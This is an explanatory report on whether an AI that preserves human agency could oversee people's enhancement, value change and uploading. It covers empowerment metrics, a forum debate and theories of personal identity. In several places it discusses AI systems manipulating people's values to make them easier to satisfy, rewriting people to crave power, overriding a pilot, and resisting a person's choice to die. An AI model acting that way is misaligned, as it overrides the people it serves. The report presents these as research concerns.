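# Human self-modification, enhancement and uploading under a superintelligence that protects human agency

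## The question and the changes it concerns

Self-modification is a deliberate change to one's own mind, whether to its abilities, its values or what it runs on. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, could offer people much larger changes than medicine does now. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that very capable AI should protect human agency, a person's ability to form goals and act effectively on them. Self-modification complicates this because an AI has to know whose agency it is protecting, and changes to a person's mind can make that unclear.

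Suppose a schoolteacher, Ruth, has the help of an agency-preserving AI, one whose objective is to keep or increase people's agency, whatever their particular goals. Ruth spends her evenings running a tenants' campaign against a negligent landlord. She asks the AI for a better memory, because she loses track of names and case files. The AI improves her memory, and the campaign goes better. A year later she asks for less anger, because her temper has lost her two friends. With her temper gone, the campaign seems less urgent to her, and she asks the AI to make her want to do mathematics as badly as she once wanted to beat the landlord. Finally she asks to be uploaded, because a biological brain will not last long enough for the mathematics she has in mind. The AI describes every procedure truthfully beforehand, and nobody pressures her.

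At which request, if any, does the AI start serving someone else? One possible answer is that it never does, since Ruth made each request herself. Anyone who thinks a person is a living human body will say it happens at the upload. But the Ruth who ran the campaign might have been appalled by the third request if someone had described it to her at the start, and the second request is what made the third attractive. This report calls the mind before a change the "original" and the mind after it the "successor", which leaves open whether the two are one person.

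### What agency is

Ruth's welfare, in the sense of how well her life goes for her, can rise while her agency falls, and vice versa. An AI could probably raise her welfare by keeping her mildly sedated and in pleasant company, but she would form few goals and pursue even fewer. The campaign is a clear exercise of agency, even though it exhausts her and makes her miserable for weeks at a time.

Getting what one wants is also different from agency. If the landlord sells for his own reasons, Ruth gets what she wanted without having done anything. She could also get everything she wants by coming to want very little. Freedom from interference is different too, because it requires only that nobody stand in her way. With no money, no allies and a failing memory, Ruth could be completely free in that sense and still be unable to achieve anything.

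Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) draw on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit for their account of agency in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. On this account, a person needs both several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she picks. They call the first part "non-domination", but Pettit uses that word more specifically, for the absence of anyone who could interfere with a person at will, whether or not he ever does. They also count only goals that promote the person's well-being. This makes agency depend on welfare again, because the AI must judge what is good for Ruth before it can judge how much agency she has. An AI that is to serve people whatever their goals can rely only a little on that restriction, which would largely determine which goals count for someone who is choosing new ones.

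### Why an AI might have this goal

Much work on AI safety aims to build systems that do what people intend. Mitelut and his co-authors think this goal is unsafe even if a system achieves it perfectly. In their view, safety research tends to treat human judgement as a fixed standard, independent of the AI, against which engineers can check what it does. But upbringing, poverty, culture and politics all shape what people want, and an AI that advises people every day will shape it too. A system that aims at human approval can therefore get it either by solving the person's problem or by changing what the person wants to something simpler to predict and satisfy. The second is often easier, and a system can end up doing it without malice or a desire for power.

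People might not notice if they lost their agency. Psychologists distinguish being in control from the sense of being in control. On one leading account, the brain produces that sense by predicting the result of an action and comparing the prediction with sensory feedback. An animal can use this comparison to tell whether it moved its own arm or something else did. But the comparison doesn't detect whether somebody else influenced the choice of goal, so a person can lose agency and still feel in control.

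Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four actions whose rewards vary differently but have the same average. When the person's valuations drift at random, all four actions stay in use. The researchers then add a truthful AI that has access to the person's values, recommends the action it estimates to be best, and raises the person's valuation of that action by one two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. One action then crowds out the others. Freezing the AI's information about the person's values at the starting point reduces the effect without preventing it, while a hard limit on how far the AI may move any valuation keeps the options open.

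How much this proves is debatable. The outcome follows almost directly from the feedback that the researchers wrote into the model, because a small push that keeps favouring whatever is already ahead adds up, while random pushes tend to cancel out. They acknowledge that the model is simple and call the success of the hard limit trivial. The simulation makes it credible that honest, well-meant advice can narrow a person's choices. The stronger claim, that AI systems which follow intentions will converge on agency loss, rests mostly on verbal argument.

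Their remedy is to score agency separately from the task. The AI adds up the value of the goals within people's reach and penalises any action that lowers the value of any of them, if necessary so heavily that no gain elsewhere can compensate. An obvious objection is that people already want to keep their options, so an AI that understood their intentions would respect this without a special rule. The authors answer that agency must not compete with other objectives, because a system that trades them against one another will drift towards whichever is easiest to satisfy. That argument is stronger against a crude system than against one that has correctly learned how much weight people give to running their own lives.

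The concern persists in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, in which Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call for designers to preserve human agency as a structural feature of AI systems. In one of their scenarios, junior radiologists learn to read scans from AI annotations, senior radiologists lose their unaided skill through disuse, and eventually both miss the errors that the AI misses. Their goals need not change, but they lose some of their capacity to act without the machine, which is the other half of agency.

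Mitelut and his co-authors consider an objection that bears directly on Ruth, that AIs are unlikely to modify basic human psychology. According to this objection, hunger, the need for sleep and possibly the need for sex and company are either essential to survival or encoded in the genes, and persuasion cannot overwrite them. The authors agree in part, but reply that some goals are easier to change than others. Hunger is very hard to change, while the taste for a particular dish and most social aims are easier. An AI under pressure to simplify its task would work on the goals that are easiest to change and could leave the basic drives alone. Human relationships might shrink to the minimum that people will accept. Mitelut and his co-authors think the basic needs protect only the feeling of agency, so people could keep all of them and still lose control of their world, a condition they call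 "domestication".

This is a good reply to the objection as it stands, but both sides have in mind an AI that influences people from outside, through advice and the world it builds around them. Ruth asks for a procedure that acts on the brain itself. Such a procedure may change a drive that no argument could shift, and the biological limit that the objection relies on no longer holds. The grievance is also harder to state, because Ruth, unlike the people in the simulation, asked for new valuations and was well informed when she did. If something has gone wrong by the end of her story, manipulation will not explain it.

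### Four kinds of change

Ruth's requests differ in kind, and the instruction "protect this person's agency" takes something different for granted in each.

An enhancement is a self-modification that raises an ability, such as memory, intelligence or lifespan. More ability usually means more agency, which makes enhancement look safe, but it can also change what a person wants. The instruction rests on the assumption that goals stay the same while the means of reaching them grow. That will often be true, but if Ruth could remember every broken promise word for word, she might become less forgiving, and if she could hold a long proof in her head, she might discover an interest in mathematics that she could never have had before. Learning to read changes people in a similar way, so this can hardly be a reason to refuse an enhancement. Still, the AI cannot assume that a change of ability leaves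 the rest of the person unchanged.

New ambitions are a change of values, which makes effectiveness hard to judge. To say that someone acts effectively, the AI needs a set of goals to measure her actions against. If those goals can also be changed, the AI could make Ruth effective just by giving her goals that she has already achieved. The original Ruth may see the abandoned campaign as a defeat, while her successor thinks of it as a hobby she outgrew. The definition of agency does not specify which of them the AI should consult.

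The request for less anger falls somewhere between a change to Ruth's abilities and a change to her values, depending on what her anger does. If her temper keeps wrecking things she cares about, removing it gives her more self-control, which is an ability. If anger is how she registers that the damp in her neighbours' bedrooms matters, removing it takes away part of what she cares about. An AI with a stricter rule for values than for abilities would have to settle this first, and Ruth may not know the answer herself.

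Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, is a change of substrate in which a working copy of a particular brain runs on a computer. A good imitation would not count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may match the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

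Even with a perfect emulation, it is unclear whom "this person" refers to, because people disagree about whether Ruth would survive the process or be replaced. A mistake would be much more serious than with the memory procedure. If that fails, Ruth has a bad memory but can still report the problem. Existing methods of mapping a brain in enough detail require preserving it chemically after death and cutting it into very thin slices, so if the upload is somebody else, there is no Ruth left to help. An uploaded mind would also depend on whoever runs the computer. An operator who could pause or edit it at will would dominate it in Pettit's sense, however kindly he behaved.

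Uploading also makes it possible to copy a mind. Branching, in which one mind has two or more successors at the same time, breaks the assumption that there is one person with one set of goals. Two successors of Ruth would both remember owning her flat and both intend to finish the same proof. If an AI helped one of them get the flat, the other would lose it, and it is unclear which choice would be loyal to Ruth. Copying would also distort any measure that adds up agency across people, such as the one in Mitelut's paper. An AI using such a measure might find that duplicating people is the easiest way to raise the total.

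### Where the technology stands in 2026

Brain emulation has advanced furthest in very small animals. Zanichelli's team report that models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, now reproduce some of its behaviour in a virtual body. On 3 September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The map, made by the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners, covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Earlier that year, the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part,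 the connection to the body. The model's connections also cannot change with experience, so the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, as Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reported. After the September map prompted a wave of online demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run between each pair of neurons, but it omits the exact strength and delay of those connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies or fit them.

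Human uploading does not exist. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to single connections measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who spent a year on the subject finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not in the next few years. Some people already have brain implants, but the present uses of these are much more modest than anything Ruth asks for. Neuralink's device records activity from the brain areas that control the hands and arms and turns it into commands for a computer. According to company figures collected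 in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), some paralysed participants have typed up to 40 words a minute with it. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company said in late 2026 that it had implanted more than 30 people and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, the stage that can support a later application to sell the device, which remains investigational. The device restores a large amount of agency to someone who cannot move, and it does so by reading the brain's signals, without changing memory, temper or ambitions.

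## How agency can be measured, and what happens when the person changes

We can see without a formula that an implant gives agency back to a paralysed person, but Ruth's requests are harder to judge. An AI that plans ahead to keep or increase agency also needs a way to score the futures it is choosing between. Much of the work on such scores starts from empowerment, a formal measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens.

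### Control as a channel

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, so that designers would not have to invent a new goal for every task. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. But counting actions is a poor way to measure options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They therefore used information theory, the mathematics of how much of a message survives transmission.

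In their picture the agent sends a message to itself. It performs a sequence of actions, the world distorts the effects, and some trace of them reaches the agent's sensor a few steps later. Mutual information is the number of bits that the sensor reading gives, on average, about which actions the agent took. It depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so Klyubin and colleagues take the largest value that any pattern of use could produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

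empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, I(A; S) is their mutual information, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on A. Suppose Ruth can press one of four switches. If each lights a different lamp, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of them light the same lamp, it is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If the lamps flicker at random regardless of what she presses, her empowerment is zero, no matter how many switches she has.

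Later authors usually replace the sensor reading with the state of the world. The reason, given in Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), is that an agent that maximised control over its own sensations could get a great deal of that control from a mirror.

Self-modification was part of the idea of empowerment from the start. An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have clearer effects, or by changing its own sensors and actuators. The 2005 experiments are about the second method. Klyubin's team describe a creature that lives in total darkness. If its eyes use energy, selection for empowerment will tend to remove them. But if the creature can also produce a flash of light, selection keeps both the flash and the eyes, even if seeing the flashes does it no good. An AI that maximised Ruth's empowerment would likewise have a reason to give her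 any new organ whose effects she could perceive, whether or not she had a use for it.

A commenter under Cannell's essay imagined a worse result, in which a box encrypts everything a person does and uses the output to settle the fate of the universe. Each sequence of actions leads to a different universe, so the channel capacity is enormous. But she cannot tell which sequence leads where, so she cannot bring about anything she might want. Agency requires acting effectively on goals, and channel capacity does not take goals into account.

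### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the bits and put goals in. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wants. For each possible goal the AI computes C, the discounted chance that she attains it:

C = 1 if she has already attained the goal; otherwise C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later)

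The discount factor γ is below 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes, and C is 0 for a goal that she has no chance of reaching. The probabilities come from a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, mistakes and habits included. Her individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from a list of requirements. The names of goals must not matter, only how attainable each one is. Adding a goal she cannot reach must change nothing. Delaying every goal equally must not alter which of two situations gives her more power, and if she acts in two unconnected settings, her power in them must add up. Moving some chance of success from a goal she would probably miss to one she would probably reach must raise her power. They prove that these requirements,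 with two more technical ones, determine the formula except for the choice of unit. The formula for C has weaker support, because their conditions allow several versions and they say they picked the simplest.

With ζ = 2 and no discounting, if Ruth can bring about any of 8 outcomes for certain, the sum is 8 × 1² = 8 and she has 3 bits. If she has 16 goals and a 50 per cent chance at each, the sum is 16 × ¼ = 4 and she has 2 bits. Without the exponent, she would have 3 bits in both cases. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) justify the exponent by arguing that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can only choose between two coin tosses.

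They favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If k outcomes are possible and a person can produce any of them at will, she has log₂ k bits. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever she does, then with ζ = 2 she has exactly −log₂ k bits. The encrypting box leaves its user in roughly the second position, so it scores very low despite its enormous channel capacity.

A mind that is certain to achieve one goal and can achieve no others has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however happy it is with the outcome. This is a sensible result for a measure of agency rather than satisfaction.

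So far the measure is theoretical. The 2026 paper works through small imaginary situations, including one where the AI asks for confirmation before it obeys, and leaves tests on larger systems to later work.

### What a change of values does to the score

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave Ruth's actual goals out of the formula because people's goals change and nobody can infer them reliably from behaviour. The AI only has to predict what she would do if she had each goal in turn. Suppose she can attain eight outcomes, including victory over the landlord and a particular proof. She has 3 bits while she wants the victory, and she still has 3 bits after the AI has made her want the proof. A change in her values affects the measure only if it alters what she can attain.

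This closes one loophole, because the AI would gain nothing by giving Ruth goals she had already achieved. The sum already included those goals, along with the ones she gave up.

The drawback is that the original person gets no protection either. When the AI calculates C for victory over the landlord, it models a Ruth who keeps pursuing victory until she gets it or time runs out. The real Ruth loses interest after her third request. From the original Ruth's standpoint, the chance of winning has fallen sharply, but C for winning has not changed because it is calculated for someone who still wants to win.

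Side effects count toward C. If becoming calmer lets Ruth make up with her friends, and they then help her with whatever she does, C rises for many goals. The AI would then score the loss of her temper as an enhancement without determining whether her anger was a failure of self-control or part of what she cared about.

A more drastic change shows that "possible goals" is ambiguous. Imagine a procedure after which Ruth can want nothing except the proof. If the AI keeps all eight outcomes on its list and judges that she could still bring about any of them if she wanted to, she has 3 bits. If it removes the seven she can no longer want, she has 0. Heitzig and Potham offer a variant in which every possible state of the world is a goal, which would favour the higher figure. Their reason for suggesting it, however, is that whoever writes the list of goals can distort the score by dividing some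 goals more finely than others. If the list has seven theorems and a single entry for the tenants' campaign, a change that secures the theorems but takes the campaign away from Ruth looks like a large gain.

They also mention a compromise, in which the AI weights the sum by its beliefs about a person's actual goals. Its designers would have to set how fast it learns new goals and unlearns old ones. If someone changes her values, the rate of unlearning would largely determine whom the AI serves. If it unlearned slowly, it would still give weight to the campaign years after Ruth had dropped it. A fast rate would erase the original's goals within days. The compromise would also reopen the loophole, because the AI could raise the weighted sum by moving Ruth towards easier goals.

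Enhancement scores well on this measure, perhaps too well. In one of Heitzig and Potham's hypothetical situations, a person faces k options that lead to k different outcomes, and she picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β stands for how reliably she chooses. With 19 options and β = 3, she picks correctly about 53 per cent of the time and scores 2.4 bits. If β rises to 4, she picks correctly 75 per cent of the time and scores 3.4 bits, although nothing outside her head has changed. The formula doesn't account for whether people asked for the enhancement, and Heitzig and Potham note that a model of this kind can give the AI an incentive to bring about states in which people choose better.

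The longer life that Ruth wants from the upload adds little to her measured agency if the discount factor is 0.97 a year. A theorem that she is sure to prove in a hundred years then has a C of about 0.05, and squaring cuts its contribution to about 0.002, compared with 1 for something she can have today. An AI using that factor would see little value in the upload, but its designer could choose a factor much closer to 1, which would make the AI value the upload highly.

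An uploaded Ruth depends on whoever runs her computer, but this doesn't lower her score much either. C rests on predictions of how other people will behave, so it barely falls if the operator could delete her but almost certainly won't. C therefore leaves out domination in Pettit's sense. To address a similar worry about the AI itself, Heitzig and Potham propose making it assume a small probability that it will break down or start working against people's power. Plans that leave people dependent on it then score worse. Designers could apply the same assumption to operators.

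### Copies, and who is on the list

For a group of people, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual scores into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and the positive number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI should favour those with little power. Each person contributes a term that shrinks as her power grows, so the sum is a kind of total powerlessness, and P falls as it rises. By design, adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. With ξ = 1, if two people have one bit of power each and one loses hers, no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

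This produces an odd result when a mind branches. With ξ = 1, an example value from the 2025 paper, Ruth alone at 3 bits gives a sum of one eighth and a P of 3. Adding a copy with the same power doubles the sum to a quarter, so P falls to 2. Each Ruth would then need 4 bits to bring P back to 3, and with four Ruths each would need 5. Mitelut's sum would rise with every copy, whereas P falls unless the new person has infinite power or the others gain enough to compensate. An AI that maximised P would have a standing reason to discourage people from copying themselves and, by the same arithmetic, from having children.

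This conclusion is an inference from Heitzig and Potham's formula, not one they draw themselves. It stretches their framework, which assumes a fixed set of people. They say only that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties in very large settings.

Suppose one of the two Ruths is deleted. If the AI drops her from the list, P rises from 2 back to 3, so the deletion counts as an improvement. If it keeps her on the list at 0 bits, P falls to about −0.17. Now suppose both Ruths still exist, and the AI treats them as one person acting in two places that do not affect each other. Power in unconnected settings adds up, so this person has 6 bits and P is 6. Copying Ruth can therefore double P or reduce it by a third, depending on a decision about identity that somebody has to make before the calculation starts. Uploading raises the same problem even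 without a copy, because an AI that lists only biological humans would count Ruth as lost on the day of the procedure.

### Cannell's case for empowering people

Cannell is much more enthusiastic about such changes. He opens his essay on the discussion forum LessWrong by asking readers what they would like to become in a thousand subjective years. His own answer includes escaping death and biology, moving between bodies, and perhaps splitting and merging with other minds. He suspects nearly everyone would at least want the option.

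The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals want many of the same things along the way, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence. If the thesis is right, a safe AI does not need a detailed model of anybody's values, because it can make people more powerful and let them use that power as they like. Cannell claims that as a planner comes to weigh the distant future as heavily as the present, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that best fulfils her values. He sketches the result without proving it, and accepts that it fails for some values. He thinks modelling values directly is worse, because values drift, errors in the model compound, and locking in the wrong values could be disastrous.

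Cannell cites as early evidence experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who built a software assistant to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach, without telling it what that agent wanted. In a simple grid world, the assistant opened a door and then got out of the way. But when it planned only a short distance ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but led to the reward. Cannell doubts that the method would work in a realistic world without substantial changes. The failure matters for self-modification because a person may also have to go through a period with fewer options to get what they want, such as the months spent learning to use a new mind.

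Cannell gives two reasons why such an AI would not replace Ruth with something more powerful. An agent about to die has almost no empowerment, and the AI cannot work out Ruth's power ten years from now without first finding Ruth in its forecast of that year, so the calculation includes preserving her identity. But this protection depends entirely on the procedure that recognises her. If it accepts anything with Ruth's memories, the AI is free to change everything else. In the discussion below the essay, Cannell grants that identifying the right agent over time is much of the challenge, and says that any horrible outcome would be the fault of recognition, not of empowerment as a goal.

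His answer to whether the AI would try to change people's brains and values is "yes and no". At first it would gain more by improving itself, although it could easily use a few clever words to make people seek more power. Later, human minds could become the limit on human power, and the AI would then try to alter them in ways he expects to be in people's long-term interest. Some human values might be lost, though not most. He points out that uploads competing for resources would face the same pressure anyway. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to have the AI add to the pressure. In the discussion, he adds what he calls a key caveat, that the AI might want to influence the design of posthumans in ways people would dislike.

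### Objections and replies

In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner compared values under self-modification to water running downhill. Some of it stops in a nearby pond and some reaches the ocean, and his objection to the ocean is that so many rivers lead there. He argued that an AI that only wants him to be powerful has a reason to oppose his spending that power on anything. It would do best to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power as an end in itself, and a sadist would end up wanting the same thing.

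Cannell replied that the AI has no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals and must preserve identity anyway. Steiner answered that identity would then only constrain the AI's search for the most powerful future being that still passes the test for being him. The AI could make any change the test allows. Cannell partly agreed, writing that without some mechanism to preserve identity, such an AI would want people to sacrifice constantly for the long term. Steiner's argument seems stronger. An AI may be indifferent to what Ruth wants and still care how much power she ends up with, and people who enjoy spending what they have tend to end up with less.

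Another commenter could not see how the formula would score two cases differently. In the good case, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to a person on Tuesday. In the bad case, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday she gathers more resources herself. Cannell said that an AI cleverer than people would do better to create the wealth itself. His answer is a prediction about efficiency, and he said this might change after uploading, when expanding human minds could become a better investment than expanding the AI. Heitzig and Potham's version has a somewhat firmer answer. Their AI predicts people's behaviour by averaging over all the goals they might have, so it would not expect to gain by implanting a particular one, though it might still gain by changing habits that affect every goal.

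The same commenter also doubted whether anybody has a concept of empowerment that extends to unfamiliar minds, and asked what one would buy with a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell expects some values to drift most because they have the least to do with power, but the commenter thought these values determine whether the future holds a varied civilisation or a universe full of paperclips, and that people care a great deal how they drift.

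Even a person who keeps her values may want to give up some power. In *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, Zhao gave the examples of tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, for whom losing options is part of the plan. He also cited an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing closes off options. Cannell attributed this to the setting and the short game. He argued that with limited fuel and years of life after landing, the empowering plan is to land. He also thinks that much of what looks like giving up power converts it into another form, since a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. But he concedes that some pleasures simply reduce long-term power, which is why his title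 includes "almost". He would let learned human values govern the short term. Zhao replied that nobody has said where the short term ends, and that a cut-off set too far out would lead the AI to stop people from ever spending their money.

The hardest case is someone who wants to die. Steiner noted that an AI cannot maximise the power of a dead person, so it must either change her mind or stop her. Cannell observed that humans usually try to prevent suicide too, and another reader answered that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM, another participant, imagined deciding that she had had enough after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell admitted that the AI would not want her to give up, but said that by then it might have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. Cannell also suggested that an AI serving all of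 humanity might tolerate some suicides because they would hardly lower humanity's total power. JenniferRM replied that the design has failed if she has to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to exercise a right, and that it would resist even a slight reduction in her power. She proposed that an AI should never act on people without their permission. That rule would prevent the brainwashing on Monday but would have allowed all of Ruth's requests.

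Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is no less restrictive. With ξ = 1, if a person falls from 3 bits to 0 and is still counted, the loss equals the gain from giving unlimited power to seven others who have 3 bits each. They expect their AI to give a person the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them.

Cannell's fullest defence of empowerment is a story about Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray strikes his brain and causes a small tumour. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted somebody to stop the ray, and Cannell holds that the earlier Bob's desire to live outweighs the later Bob's desire to die. He adds that the later Bob would probably accept a cure if offered one. Cannell concludes that any fully successful alignment method would prevent suicide, so he counts preventing Bob's suicide in favour of empowerment.

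The story is persuasive about Bob, but JenniferRM's speaker has no tumour and has had five centuries to think. The story also puts Cannell on the side of the original person against the successor, whereas in his case for posthuman change he is content for the AI to serve whatever people become. In terms of empowerment, the only difference is that Bob's change leads to less power and the posthuman's to more. Empowerment therefore gives no reason to prefer either of two versions of Ruth who have equal power, one of whom wants to beat the landlord and the other to finish a proof.

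## When the changed mind is still the same person

An AI that considers only power cannot choose between two equally powerful versions of Ruth. It would have a reason to choose if only one of them were really Ruth, and Cannell's defence of empowerment assumes that the AI can tell. To do that, it needs a criterion of personal identity, which states what makes a person at one time and a person at a later time the same person. Being the same person is different from being alike, since two new coins from one mint are alike but are still two coins, and Ruth is one woman at six and at forty even though she has changed greatly.

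The answer seems to matter a lot. If the successor is Ruth, she keeps the flat, owes whatever Ruth promised, and can ask for further changes in her own right. If she is somebody else, the AI has helped a stranger take over Ruth's life.

### What the main accounts say about each change

On the bodily account, a person is a living organism, or perhaps just its brain, and lasts as long as that organism or brain does. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, defends this with a general principle about material things. A material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as a human body does through its metabolism, but not all at once. Moving it therefore requires moving at least some of its matter, so a dog can't be sent by telegraph. Scanning Ruth's brain gives the computer only a description of it, while the brain itself stays behind, whole or in slices.

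On this account, survival does not depend on character. Ruth could wake from an operation with the landlord's values and still be Ruth, since the same brain would be in the same skull. Gradual neuron replacement is less clear. Her matter is never replaced all at once, so Olson's principle alone does not rule out her survival. But someone who thinks Ruth is a living brain will say that she ends before the last neuron is replaced. Turner and Schneider (2020) describe a view of this kind in *Could You Merge With AI?*, on which thought cannot transfer to a new material and replacing brain tissue with AI components is unsafe.

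On the psychological account, identity depends on memories, beliefs, intentions and temperament. In the most popular version, as given in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024), a later person is you if chains of similarity and causal dependence connect her mental states to yours, and nobody else has the same connection to you. Ruth at eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being six.

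A better memory strengthens these chains. Turner and Schneider point out that even a wearable camera could do so, by bringing back experiences its owner would otherwise have lost. They see more risk under a rival psychological theory, the narrative view, which also requires people to make sense of their lives as a story. If a device composes the story, it is unclear whether the person still meets that condition. A radical change of character could break the chains. But Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks a person could survive even having his whole cognitive architecture replaced, if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. By that standard, Ruth is still the same person after her changes, which are spread over several years.

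Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity Weir calls by far the most influential in recent history, accepted a psychological account of it but denied that identity is what matters. If being the same person consists only in psychological connections, anyone who knows how strong those connections are knows everything there is to know. Whether to call the resulting person "Ruth" is then a choice of words, like deciding whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Parfit thought Ruth could still reasonably want someone in the future to remember her life and carry out her plans, though she has less reason to care as the connections weaken.

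The accounts disagree most about uploading. The last two rows of the table assume that a computer can be conscious.

| Change | Bodily or brain continuity | Psychological continuity | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory upgrade | Same person, if the living brain stays in place | Same person | Nearly everything that matters remains |
| Change of character | Same person | Same person if gradual, doubtful if sudden and large | Less remains, depending on the size of the change |
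| Gradual neuron replacement | Disputed, but not the same person if she is a living brain | Same person | About as good as ordinary survival |
| Upload that destroys the brain | Death | Same person, if there is only one upload | About as good as ordinary survival |

An AI that deferred to philosophers about what makes someone the same person over time would get little help, because they disagree. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Another 12 per cent favoured the view that identity is a further fact, beyond anything about body or mind. The survey had no question about uploading, but it included one about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. On that question, 38 per cent leaned towards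 survival and 31 per cent towards death.

### Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace one per cent of his brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the lost tissue did, and after 100 months no tissue remains. The argument runs as follows:

1. After each operation, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of all 100 operations, the man at the end is the same person as the Dave who started.
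3. So Dave survives as a wholly artificial system.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Chalmers defends the first by asking what rejecting it would imply. Replacing one per cent of the brain seems too small a change to turn a man into somebody else, and anyone who disagrees can consider smaller and smaller pieces. A critic who still disagrees eventually has to hold that replacing one neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of brain cells may be killing people all the time without their noticing.

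The result would be worthless to Dave if the silicon had no experiences. Chalmers argues that Dave's consciousness must vanish at one particular replacement, fade over many, or stay. If it vanished, whether he was conscious would depend on a single neuron or something even smaller. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, while sincerely describing the colours around him. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays. Turner and Schneider describe a test in which patients with experimental chips report whether any of their experience has gone. This could expose a chip that works badly. But a chip that perfectly imitates the lost tissue would leave the patient's reports unchanged whether or not his experience had faded, so the test cannot check the case Chalmers has in mind.

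Chalmers adds a second argument, for a process that takes hours while Dave stays awake. Replacing a neuron doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness, and if nothing interrupts it from one moment to the next, nothing interrupts it over the whole process. Dave then has a single stream of consciousness from start to finish, which means the original person survives. Chalmers then imagines the process taking minutes, then seconds, and finally happening all at once, which is destructive uploading. If Dave survives the slow version, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive a faster one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but says he would hesitate before the destructive kind.

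Weir has a good reply to the first premise. He thinks he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of that size, but it does not follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. So the smallness of each step does not show that a person would survive the whole replacement. Silicon circuits differ from Lego because they preserve the brain's functions, but whether preserving function preserves the person is the point in dispute. Weir also discusses an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider to the second argument. Experience might continue at every moment of the process and still change owner, with Dave having the early experiences and a new mind having the later ones. Calling the stream "single" assumes that this does not happen.

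A critic can also accept the slow process and reject the instant one, by holding that the half-replaced Daves carry identity from the first Dave to the last. Similarly, people tend to think that a ship given new planks over the years remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a different one. Chalmers considers this a pessimist's best reply, but he doubts that the comparison transfers to people, because the question about the ship seems to be partly about words.

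### The objection that a copy is not a continuation

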